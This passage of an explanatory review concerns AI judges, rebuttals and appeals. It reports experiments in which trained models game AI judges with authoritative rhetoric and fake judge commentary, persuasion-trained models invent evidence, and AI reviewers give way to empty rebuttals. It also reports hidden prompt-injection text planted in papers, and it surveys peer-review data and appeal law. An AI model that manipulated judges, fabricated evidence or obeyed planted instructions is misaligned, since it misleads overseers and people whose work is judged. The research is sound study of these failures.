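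Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, even though the judge was instructed throughout to ignore persuasive language. The solver began to write in an authoritative tone, take unjustified shortcuts and declare problems flawed. It also added commentary disguised as the judge's or an opponent's assessment, and about 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

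In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top letter. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the solver must count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, which gave 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The solver filled much of its solution with imagined approval from the judge and a critic, and never defended its assumption. The judge repeated the solver's reasoning and accepted it.

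With a critic, the judge's verdicts continued to track the right answers for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on known answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Two points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the fact that accuracy held steady after its peak instead of falling. An operator without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

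The comparison rests on few runs, pooling three without a critic and four with one, and there was a single run on known answers. The researchers warn that their statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates how certain the difference in peaks is. Training with a critic had a quarter of the learning rate and used only about half of each batch to improve solutions, so slower training may explain some of the delay before the judge became unreliable.

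Two simpler defences failed. The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side than when it read one at a time. Side-by-side comparison had preserved more right answers in *Challenging the Evaluator*, but the models there weren't being trained against the judge. Making the model write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and didn't stop the later decline.

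Training on known answers improved results much more on practice problems than on new ones, while the gains from training on the judge's verdicts carried over better to new problems. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little from problem to problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. This fits the definition of manipulation as a means that works whether or not the verdict was right. Once a model finds such a means, it can use it on every question, whereas a good argument about one line of a proof helps only with that proof.

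### A rebuttal turn

The third procedure includes something close to an appeal in training, since the solver can reply after the critic objects to its answer. But the judge hasn't yet given a verdict at that point, so the procedure doesn't test whether the judge would back down from one.

In early trials with the ordinary judge, the rebuttal brought no benefit because the critic alone kept the judge reliable. The rebuttal did help after Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge stayed reliable longest with both the critic and the rebuttal, and failed soonest with neither. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, it came close to its accuracy under the ordinary judge with a critic alone.

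In one exchange, the solver had to find x + y, given that y is three quarters of x and that xʸ = yˣ. It correctly found that x is 256/81 and y is 64/27. The critic named no error, but urged the judge to look closely at a derivative in the solution. The solver restated the derivative, explained where it was positive and negative, and called the critique baseless. The judge sided with the solver. The derivative played no part in calculating x and y, and the judge could have checked the answer by substituting the two values into xʸ = yˣ, since both sides of the equation equal 4/3 raised to the power 256/27.

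That rebuttal gave the judge something to check, but the reward depended only on winning, so a solver with a wrong answer gained nothing by admitting it. As training went on, the solver's rebuttals filled with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, all of which a solver can use just as easily when it is wrong. With the weakened judge, the critic bluffed too, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem.

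The researchers still consider the result tentatively good news, because the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and the solver's first answers improved. In a blog post about the study, they explain that they would keep only those first answers when the model is deployed. The critic and the rebuttal exist to make the training reward more accurate, and how they argue matters less. That reasoning doesn't cover a model that will later write appeals on behalf of students or users, because such a model may well keep using the rhetoric it practised in training.

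A further experiment suggests that a valid objection can fail even when the party making it has assessed the case correctly. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to assess solutions from a frozen solver, using known answers to set the rewards. When they rewarded the critic for assessing the solutions correctly itself, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too erratic for the critic to learn from or too hard to change.

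### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early trials without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every exchange. The judge favoured length, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words in separate runs and deducted reward for any excess. Accuracy did not collapse under any of the three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

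The critic also had the advantage of reading the solution before choosing its attack. The liar in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment likewise did better when it could adapt to the honest player. A word limit doesn't remove this advantage, but it stops the critic from exploiting the judge's preference for length.

A 150-word limit may be too short for a critic to explain a subtle error. The student's point about line 3 fits easily, but an objection to a long proof might not. An operator could reasonably try a word limit on appeals, with an exception for attached evidence. But Kenton and colleagues tested limits only on models in training, not on people with a grievance.

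Instructions could not replace the limit. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that mattered. This critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic told to attack. A solver told to give wrong but convincing answers also learned to ignore its instructions and solve the problems, apparently because that was the easier way to win.

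Wells and colleagues (2026) had less success in controlling the critic. According to Kenton and colleagues, the Wells experiment also trained models to debate mathematics before a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the problem worsened as training continued.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of problems. In the other experiment, the model could solve most of the problems before training, so the researchers limited its reasoning to make room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find and can gain reward mainly by attacking sound work. The word limit may matter just as much, though, because their own critic took over when there was no word limit.

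An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), is less useful for comparison. It reported that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained to win, but the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether training improved the answers.

It is also unclear how much the critic's own training matters. Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics did no better than having no critic, and concluded that the solver and critic must train together. But they also cite an experiment that approximated training by selecting the best of many attempts. In that experiment, critics helped, and optimising them added little. The question matters because a frozen critic would be much simpler for an operator to run.

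### When persuasion is the goal

In the experiments so far, the model was supposed to solve problems, and persuasion was a side effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded persuasion directly. They used 1,221 criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. One model, acting as prosecutor, had three turns to persuade another, acting as juror, to convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, however strong or weak the case was.

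After 100 training steps against a juror whose probability started at 10%, Qwen3-4B raised it by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 49 before training. It also invented more than six pieces of evidence per case, up from about one. It more often misrepresented real evidence and pressed the juror outright to change its belief. Qwen3-8B changed similarly. This behavior carried over to tasks the models had not trained on, where they sold houses or gave nutrition advice.

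The tactics associated with larger changes in the juror's belief included logical argument as well as false evidence and misrepresentation. The reward didn't depend on whether a tactic was honest, so training could favour whichever tactics were easiest for the model to use.

The prosecutor invented evidence more often when the juror was sceptical. At the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor used false evidence in 73% of cases against a juror that started at 50%, and in nearly all cases against one that started at 10%. The more sceptical juror was still persuaded, finishing at about 96%. Making a judge harder to persuade without making it better at checking may give the parties more reason to make things up.

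Some of the models' false claims were probably not deliberate. As training progressed, the models became worse at recognising their own false claims, especially when questioned mid-case. Wei and colleagues then trained them to recognise such claims almost perfectly, but the models used about as many improper tactics as before. Asking a party whether its evidence is genuine is therefore a weak safeguard. In this experiment, a separate model could find the false claims by comparing them with the list of evidence, and an operator could run the same check on any appeal that cites documents.

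Telling the prosecutor which tactics were improper helped at first, as did having it imitate honest examples, but both effects faded once training rewarded persuasion alone. In their private reasoning, the models sometimes identified a tactic as forbidden just before using it. Deducting 0.3 per improper tactic from the reward worked better, reducing the number of such tactics by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. When the models had first imitated honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 72% and 61%.

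The deductions also made training less effective at increasing persuasion. With persuasion as the only goal, training increased the change in the juror's belief by about 76% and 132% for the two models. With the deductions, the increases were 27% and 26%, or 31% and 49% after the honest examples. The deductions reduced coercion more than distortion, which is unfortunate for a judge because a false document is harder to dismiss than a threat.

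These reductions may also be overstated. The same model looked for improper tactics during training, counted them afterwards, and played the juror. The prosecutor could have learned to evade detection by that model instead of becoming more honest. A different auditor, or people reading a sample of the arguments, could test this.

### Judging without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues could tell when their judge was wrong because every problem had a known answer, but most appeals have none. Whether a post was harassment or an essay deserved a first-class mark depends partly on judgement, and the researchers expect judges to find it harder in such cases to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. Even in mathematics, the researchers measured only whether the final answer was right, so a solver could earn full credit for a flawed proof that reached the right answer. The student's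 appeal about line 3 concerns the kind of step this measure ignores.

For tasks without an answer key, the DeepMind team suggests using a more powerful judge that is kept out of training to stand in for the truth. But that judge can share the training judge's weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reasoned before scoring produced better models than judges that didn't, according to a stronger reference judge. Yet with enough training, even the small Llama 3.1 8B learned to write in ways that won over much stronger judges, including gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. An operator therefore can't rely on a rising score from a second AI judge to show that a model's answers, or its appeals, have improved. People would have to check a sample against the facts, and spend longer on it than the three minutes that Wen and colleagues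 gave their readers.

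## Author rebuttals in scientific peer review

Scientific peer review has the best public record of people responding to those who judge them. At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, the authors reply in a rebuttal, and the reviewers can then change their scores. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, publishes the reviews and replies even for papers it rejects.

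An ICLR paper usually has three to five reviewers. Each writes a review and gives an overall rating, which in 2024 and 2025 could be 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. The authors then have about two weeks to clear up misunderstandings, report new experiments or revise the paper. Reviewers can ask further questions and update their ratings. A senior researcher called an area chair reads the whole exchange before recommending a decision.

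Other conferences allow less. The Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) intends rebuttals mainly for correcting factual errors, and its *New this year* (2026) limits them to one page with no links and no changes to the paper. ICCAD, a chip-design conference, asks authors in its *Author Rebuttal Phase Instructions* to point reviewers to the relevant parts of the submitted text. Reviewers can easily check that kind of reply, but authors who need a new experiment to answer a criticism have less room to make their case.

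### Score changes at ICLR

ICLR's review site overwrites old scores, but a separate archive, described in *Paper Copilot* (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025), saved them. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues could therefore compare about 73,000 scores before and after rebuttals in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025).

| Change in score | Share of scores, 2024 | Share of scores, 2025 | Average score before and after, 2025 | Reviews to which authors replied, 2025 |
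|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 75% | 4.8 and 4.8 | 66% |
| Up | 17% | 23% | 4.6 and 6.3 | 96% |
| Down | 1% | 1% | 6.0 and 4.1 | 84% |

These figures imply that in 2025 scores rose in about 30% of the reviews that authors answered and in 4% of those they didn't. The replies may not have caused the whole difference, because authors with hopeless scores often don't reply. Kargaran and colleagues also found that many scores changed, mostly upwards, within an hour of the reviews' release, and few authors could have finished a rebuttal by then.

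Most score changes affected borderline papers. The most common change was from 5 to 6, followed by 6 to 8 and 3 to 5. Only a modest share of scores changed, but most papers had four reviewers, so Yang and colleagues found that 54.8% of papers in 2025 had a change in rating. ICLR accepts roughly 30% of papers, and nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before rebuttals had dropped out of it afterwards. In 2025, ICLR accepted 56% of papers whose average rating rose and 8% of those whose average stayed the same.

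Other conferences report different rates of score changes. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) cites figures of 10% of reviews at NeurIPS 2016 and 13% at ACL 2018. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) found that 29.7% of overall scores changed in the reviews it examined, mostly by half a point. ICLR's scale doesn't allow half-point changes, so differences between scales may explain part of the variation.

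### What went with a higher score

Kargaran and colleagues had GPT-4o label the strategies authors used in a sample of 4,000 papers, then fitted a statistical model to predict which scores would change. In the table, a positive number means a feature went with higher scores. The features share a scale, so the sizes of their numbers are roughly comparable.

| Feature | Association with a rise |
|---|---|
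| Reviewer's own first score | −1.01 |
| Average first score from the other reviewers | +0.55 |
| Evidence-backed clarification | +0.23 |
| Bare agreement or disagreement | +0.19 |
| Details of the method | −0.15 |
| Generic or vague defence | −0.29 |

Reviewers raised their scores most often when they had initially scored a paper low and the other reviewers had scored it high. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) found much the same at ACL 2018, where author responses had only a marginal effect. At ICLR, disagreement between reviewers fell by 9–10% overall after rebuttals, and by 48% in 2025 for papers the conference chose for talks.

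It can be sensible for reviewers to move towards each other's scores if they judged the paper independently. But Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from invented colleagues. AI judges in *Jagged Judges* similarly gave way to an invented consensus. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised trial at another conference, ICML, that found no evidence of herding in reviewers' discussions.

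Evidence-backed clarification was associated with higher scores, but bare agreement or disagreement was almost as strongly associated with them. Both estimates varied considerably between runs of the model. The agreement-or-disagreement category combines authors who flatly contradict a reviewer with authors who concede the point, so the data can't show whether contradiction without evidence raised scores.

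### Why these records can't show who was right

Kargaran and colleagues report correlations and make no causal claims. The records also lack ground truth, and ICLR's final decision can't provide it because the area chair bases that decision partly on the reviewers' scores.

A reviewer who raises a score from 5 to 6 may have realised that they misread the paper, like the judge that misread line 3 of the student's proof. They may also have given in to a persistent author or followed the other reviewers. Or the authors may have improved the paper, in which case both scores could be right, the first for the old version and the second for the new one. A student who rewrites a flawed line 3 after getting the mark also earns a higher mark without showing that the first was wrong.

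The 75% of scores that didn't change are just as hard to interpret. The reviewers may have been right the first time, or they may have ignored the rebuttal. In 2025, reviewers took part in the discussion in only 39% of the cases where the score stayed the same.

Some of these reviewers also had help from AI. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that language models wrote or altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at several AI conferences. Such records are therefore an imperfect baseline for how people respond to rebuttals.

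### Human reviewers and a genuine correction

Liu and colleagues tested whether reviewers stick too closely to their first scores, a bias known as anchoring. They asked 108 researchers to review a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. One group saw the full animation, in which the new method scored about 0.4 points higher than the old one on a five-point scale. The other group saw a frozen frame in which the improvement was only 0.02.

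The second group initially scored the paper's evaluation lower than the other group did. After the second group had submitted their reviews, the experimenters blamed the frozen graph on a technical error, showed them the animation and let them revise their scores. The experimenters then found no significant difference between the groups.

The reviewers seem to have taken a sound correction fully into account. But the two groups' first overall scores differed only slightly (p = 0.058), so anchoring would have been hard to detect in those scores. Because the error was technical, reviewers could also change their minds without admitting a mistake of their own. None received an empty rebuttal, so the experiment can't show whether they would have resisted one.

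### AI referees and rebuttals without evidence

Wang and colleagues tested the opposite case on 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The conference had accepted 25 of them for talks, 25 for shorter "spotlight" presentations and 25 for posters, and had rejected the other 25. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 reviewed each paper and scored it from 0 to 10. The researchers then answered the criticisms with a confident, automatically generated rebuttal that contained no new evidence, and recorded the new score.

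Scores rose by 0.53 points on average, 0.42 for Gemini and 0.65 for GPT, and none fell. In the study's text, 81% of papers received a higher score, but in the caption to its graph the figure is 89% of cases. The two percentages may measure different things, but the study doesn't explain the difference. Scores rose about as much for papers chosen for talks as for rejected ones.

The experiment included no rebuttals with evidence, so it can't show whether the AI referees would have responded more strongly to a good argument. It also had no neutral request as a control, so some of the rise in scores might have happened anyway, although random variation alone would have pushed some scores down. The researchers didn't establish which of the original criticisms were valid, so some of the higher scores may have been closer to what the paper deserved.

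AI reviewers don't necessarily give way more easily than people, even though 81% of the AI referees' scores rose and only 23% of human scores did at ICLR in 2025. If none of the AI referees' scores fell and the average change was 0.53, the scores that rose did so by only about 0.65 points on average. The AI referees must often have moved by less than a point, which ICLR's human reviewers couldn't do. Many of the human reviewers also received real evidence, and others received no reply at all.

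If only some authors raised their scores with empty rebuttals, their papers would move ahead of papers whose authors answered honestly or accepted a fair criticism. The ranking would stay the same if every author sent an empty rebuttal and every score rose by the same amount.

Honest authors may face another disadvantage. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the papers' main claims in cautious language, scores fell by 0.39 points on average. They conclude that AI referees penalise caution, but their results support this better for Gemini than for GPT. Gemini's scores fell by 0.52 with cautious wording and 0.10 with bold wording. GPT's fell by similar amounts, 0.26 for cautious wording and 0.24 for bold. An author who admits the limits of an experiment might therefore lose marks, at least with a referee like Gemini.

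### Whether rebuttals made AI reviewers more accurate

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) compared AI reviewers' recommendations with ICLR's decisions on 1,963 papers. The reviewers were copies of one open model, gpt-oss-120b, instructed to prioritise different things. For example, the "theorist" emphasised formal reasoning and the "pedagogical" reviewer clarity. Another AI agent read the reviews and wrote a rebuttal for the authors, and each reviewer could then respond once.

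The AI reviewers agreed less with ICLR's decisions after the rebuttals. The theorist's macro-F1 score dropped from 71.9 to 63.6 out of 100, and the pedagogical reviewer's from 68.2 to 63.0. The reviewers stopped rejecting some papers that ICLR had accepted, but they also accepted more that it had rejected. If ICLR's decisions were right, the harmful changes outweighed the corrections.

Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy, but the set-up may also have contributed. The AI agent wrote a rebuttal for every paper, good or bad, so the existence of an appeal gave no information about a paper's merit. Its rebuttals could also propose to release code or run further experiments. A reviewer who accepts such a promise isn't necessarily being sycophantic, but is still giving credit for work that nobody has done.

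ICLR's decisions are also a weak ground truth, because ICLR made them after real authors had replied and sometimes revised their papers, while the AI reviewers read rebuttals written by a model. It is unclear how the AI reviewers would have responded to real rebuttals.

The study's most accurate AI set-up, in which another agent combined all the reviews, matched 81.8% of ICLR's decisions, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The human reviewers had an advantage because the area chairs read their reviews before deciding.

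### Testing sound and empty rebuttals together

None of these experiments compared how the same reviewers responded to sound and empty rebuttals. The human trial used only a sound correction, Wang and colleagues used only empty rebuttals, and Sahu and colleagues didn't separate the two. We therefore can't calculate how much more often any of these reviewers accepted a sound rebuttal than an empty one.

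*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a test called Rebuttal Bench, which gives a model the reviewers' comments on a real paper and the authors' reply. The model must decide whether the reply resolves each criticism fully, partly or not at all, or deflects it, and identify what kind of evidence the authors offered. Some replies sound convincing but substitute a weaker laboratory test for the one the reviewer requested. In other cases, a reviewer later says they are satisfied, but the instructions forbid the model to treat this as proof that the criticism was resolved.

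Rebuttal Bench tests whether a model can recognise an adequate answer to someone else's criticism. A reviewer defending its own criticism might do worse. Many models did worse when they received a challenge as a reply than when they compared two answers side by side.

A stronger trial could use papers with planted errors. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) created 783 such cases to test an AI review system, which found 64% of the errors. Researchers could reply with a confident denial when the reviewer correctly identified an error, and with a specific correction when it objected to a sound passage. This would measure how often the reviewer abandoned valid criticisms and how often it withdrew mistaken ones.

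Such a trial would need to check the facts in each rebuttal, especially if a model wrote it. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) warns that models trained to write rebuttals directly often invent experimental results. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to tailor persuasive rebuttals to each reviewer. To keep it from fabricating data, its developers left comments about experimental results out of its training, so it was not trained on a kind of criticism that authors often need to answer.

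### Instructions hidden in papers

Authors can also try to influence an AI reviewer before it writes its review. Wang and colleagues report that in 2025 investigators found 17 computer science preprints, by researchers from 14 institutions, with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a positive review. The instructions were in white or tiny text that human readers would not see. This is clearly manipulation, because the same instructions would work just as well in a worthless paper.

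*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several AI review systems by inserting text of this kind after each paper's conclusion. One system's scores changed little, possibly because it passed its reviews to a second reviewer that never saw the inserted text. The system developed for the study had the smallest average change, but its scores varied widely from paper to paper. An operator should therefore check the changes in individual scores as well as the average.

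Even if hidden text were removed, authors could still use ordinary sentences to influence an AI reviewer. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) found that an AI reviewer could treat a missing experiment as a deliberate choice after the authors added a paragraph explaining why they left it out. Such a paragraph is a rebuttal written in advance. It may be legitimate, so the reviewer has to assess whether the reason is good enough.

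### How conferences let authors answer AI reviews

The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review, which contained no scores or recommendations. AAAI had tested the system against manipulative text in papers, according to its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025).

Biswas and colleagues describe a two-stage process. In the first stage, an AI and at least two people reviewed each paper, and senior committee members decided which papers would continue. Authors whose papers continued could then respond to all their reviews, including the AI's, before people discussed the papers and made the final decisions. The AI never ruled on a rebuttal, so authors couldn't use flattery or persistence to get it to raise its score.

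In the first stage, committee members could consider the AI review when rejecting a paper, and its authors had no chance to correct the review first. In a voluntary survey, respondents rated AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but also somewhat more likely to contain them. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. But with nearly 23,000 papers, mistakes in the reviews could still have affected many decisions.

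A conference could have another model challenge an AI review before anyone relies on it. In *DIAGPaper* (2026), an AI agent plays the author and disputes each criticism for up to three rounds, using evidence from the paper under review, to filter out unfounded criticisms. This could help authors who don't get a rebuttal, but a model still decides which criticisms are valid.

In 2026, ICML barred reviewers from delegating the evaluation of papers to language models, although it let some use them to understand a paper or polish a review, according to its *Intro LLM Policy*. *AI's latest casualty* reports that the conference rejected about 500 papers without further review because reviewers linked to them had broken a stricter policy that banned AI altogether.

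In 2026, ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Two automated detectors checked for reviews written entirely by a model, and area chairs considered the warnings when judging a review's quality. An author answering an AI-assisted review was therefore still officially addressing a person.

ICLR also used software to find references to papers that don't exist. The software made many mistakes, such as flagging foreign titles that authors had translated into English. According to ICLR's retrospective (2026), at least three people checked each flagged paper before the conference rejected it, and the authors could still appeal. Such an appeal is easy to settle because the authors only have to show that the cited work exists.

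Rebuttals at the same conference ran into a much more serious problem in November 2025, when someone exploited a flaw in the review site and circulated the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 papers. People might have been exploiting the flaw since the discussion period began. ICLR found that outsiders had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and it learned of possible collusion between authors and reviewers.

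ICLR couldn't tell which score changes came from good arguments and which came from threats or bribes. It froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its state before the rebuttals, and assigned new area chairs. These chairs read the original reviews and the authors' replies, and judged how the discussion would have ended without interference. The reset erased legitimate score increases along with corrupt ones, but authors with good answers still had their arguments considered by a chair nobody had yet been able to pressure.

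## Legal rights of appeal and platform practice

ICLR's remedy, in which new area chairs worked from the written reviews and replies, resembles what appeal courts do. Almost everyone who appeals to a court has lost and wants a different result, so courts developed rules for hearing them without having to take their word. The examples here come from England and Wales and the US federal courts.

### What courts require of an appeal

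A party who appeals in a civil case in England and Wales must state the grounds in writing and usually needs permission. A judge gives permission only if the appeal has a real prospect of success or there is some other compelling reason to hear it. To win, the party must show that the decision was wrong or that a serious irregularity made it unjust, so being unable to afford the loss is not a ground.

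Requiring appellants to state their grounds mainly keeps courts from yielding to pressure, but it also helps a party with a good case by directing the court to the disputed point. An operator can easily require grounds for appeals to an AI judge, but someone must check them, because software can generate plausible grounds for any appeal.

English appeal courts don't normally hear evidence that the first court didn't have. Under *Ladd v Marshall* (1954), which still guides them, new evidence must be credible, likely to have an important influence on the result, and unobtainable for the trial with reasonable diligence. This stops a party from losing and then looking for a friendlier expert, like a student who gets a bad mark, asks ten professors and forwards the best three replies. Conferences that bar new experiments from rebuttals set a similar limit.

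Courts can fairly limit new evidence on appeal because the trial gave both sides a chance to present theirs. Many AI judges reach a verdict without asking the judged party anything, so the appeal is that party's first chance to produce a document or explain the context. An operator who copied the courts' rule would dismiss valid appeals. It would be better to accept any checkable evidence at the first appeal and limit new evidence only in later ones.

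### Who hears the appeal, and how much they defer

American federal law bars judges from hearing appeals from cases they tried. The rule mainly protects valid appeals, because people are reluctant to admit their own mistakes. It also offers some protection against pressure, because a party who has worn down one judge has to start again with another.

A fresh copy of an AI judge has no earlier answer to defend, but it shares the original's biases, such as a preference for long essays. Review by a different model or a person comes closer to what the courts' rule achieves.

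American appeal courts decide questions of law afresh but leave a trial judge's findings of fact in place unless they are clearly erroneous. If the evidence supports two views, the trial judge's choice stands, even if the appeal court would have chosen the other. Courts accept that this leaves some wrong findings in place because it also means they overturn fewer correct ones.

Appeals courts defer to trial judges partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses. That reason doesn't apply when a second AI judge reads the same proof as the first, but a verdict from a usually accurate judge should still take strong evidence to overturn. An operator could tell the reviewing judge to reverse only clear errors, but should test on cases with known answers whether the instruction changes which verdicts it reverses. The reviewer should also reach its own conclusion before it sees the first verdict,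 because the judges in Brown and colleagues' study abandoned correct findings after reading that an expert disagreed.

### Written reasons and finality

English judges must explain their decisions well enough for the losing side to see why it lost. A party can then point to an argument the judge ignored, and a higher court can spot an unsupported concession. An AI judge can write reasons easily, but Dutta and Moharir's experiments showed that it writes them just as fluently for a reversal it shouldn't have made, so its reasons are most useful as claims for someone else to check.

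Courts also stop hearing the same dispute. After a final judgment, the parties generally can't litigate the same claim again, and the English Court of Appeal reopens a finished appeal only in exceptional circumstances, to avoid real injustice. Without such a rule, persistence would pay. Suppose a reviewer wrongly overturns 5% of right verdicts, and each attempt is independent. A party with a bad case who could try ten times would win at least once with a probability of 40%:

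1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A limit on repeated appeals matters more for an AI judge than for a court, because an AI judge's answers vary from run to run and software can resubmit an appeal at almost no cost. But refusing further appeals does harm if nobody properly considered the original one. The limit should have an exception for evidence the party could not have supplied earlier.

### The right to contest an automated decision

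European law gives many people a right to a hearing after an automated decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

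A lecturer who approves whatever mark an AI judge proposes may not take the mark outside Article 22, though a university could argue that the decision is then not "solely" automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, and the same reasoning could apply to a proposed mark.

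Article 22 may still change because the European Commission has proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, said in *The Digital Omnibus* that the proposal would weaken the article, and reported that an early draft by the member states had dropped the amendment. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* of the same date. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they will next negotiate with the other EU institutions. Article 22 applies as it stands until a new law amends it.

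### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has more detailed rules for online platforms, and has applied to all but the smallest since February 2024. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain free of charge about a removed post or a suspended account. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and must send a reasoned reply. It may use AI but not rely solely on automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

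Letting the person who reported a post complain brings in someone with a reason to point out harassment the platform has missed.

Article 21 of the DSA lets a user take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform. The body's decision isn't binding, but the platform must engage with it in good faith. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. A user who loses doesn't normally have to cover the platform's costs, so fees do little to deter weak appeals. Instead, the DSA lets a platform refuse to take part if a body has already resolved a dispute about the same content on the same grounds. After a warning, the platform must also suspend, for a reasonable period, its handling of complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

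In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that the appeal systems of Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain themselves or attach evidence. Meta, which owns both, denied breaking the law. A right to appeal is of little use when users can't give reasons, because the reviewer then has to find any error without their help.

### The explanation right whose date only partly moved

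*Article 86* of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation. A person can ask the organisation that used an AI system what role the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The annex includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, so the right should cover exam marking, but the annex doesn't include ordinary content moderation.

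Article 86 could make appeals better, even though it doesn't give anyone a right to a new decision. A student who learns that the judge objected to line 3 can answer that objection instead of having to guess it from the mark alone.

A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Act's remaining provisions, except those lawmakers had postponed, began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is one of the provisions that took effect that day. But under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A university could therefore argue today that Article 86 is in force but that no marking system yet counts as high-risk. The wording supports this argument, though a court might disagree.

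Under the amended Act, the obligations apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private college that buys a marking system in 2027 and never changes it might never have to explain its marks under Article 86.

### Meta's account bans

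Disputes over Meta's account bans show what can happen when valid appeals go unheard. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) draws on New York Times reporting to describe the case of Camille Hanson and her husband, who live in Portugal and ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta told Hanson that the accounts had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta refused and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

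That sentence resembles the courts' rule on finality, but a court would first have given her a hearing. Constantin describes the appeal as automated. If no person supervised the refusal, it is hard to reconcile with Article 20 of the DSA, which covers users in Portugal. Article 21 would also have let her go to an outside body, regardless of what Meta wrote about further review.

Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, and Meta then shut them down over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to an American regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but Meta restored the accounts only after the New York Times intervened. Evidence of hacking may not appear in the posts, so a reviewer who rereads only the posts could keep reaching the same wrong verdict.

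Meta announced in March that AI would judge more accounts and handle more appeals, and later laid off people who had done that work. Its spokesman said the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said older tools had banned the five accounts a newspaper asked about. The 13% figure doesn't show how many of the mistakes are wrongful bans. If human staff made 30 wrongful bans and missed 70 violations, an AI that made 45 wrongful bans and missed 42 violations would make 13% fewer mistakes while wrongly banning 50% more people.

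### What the Oversight Board found

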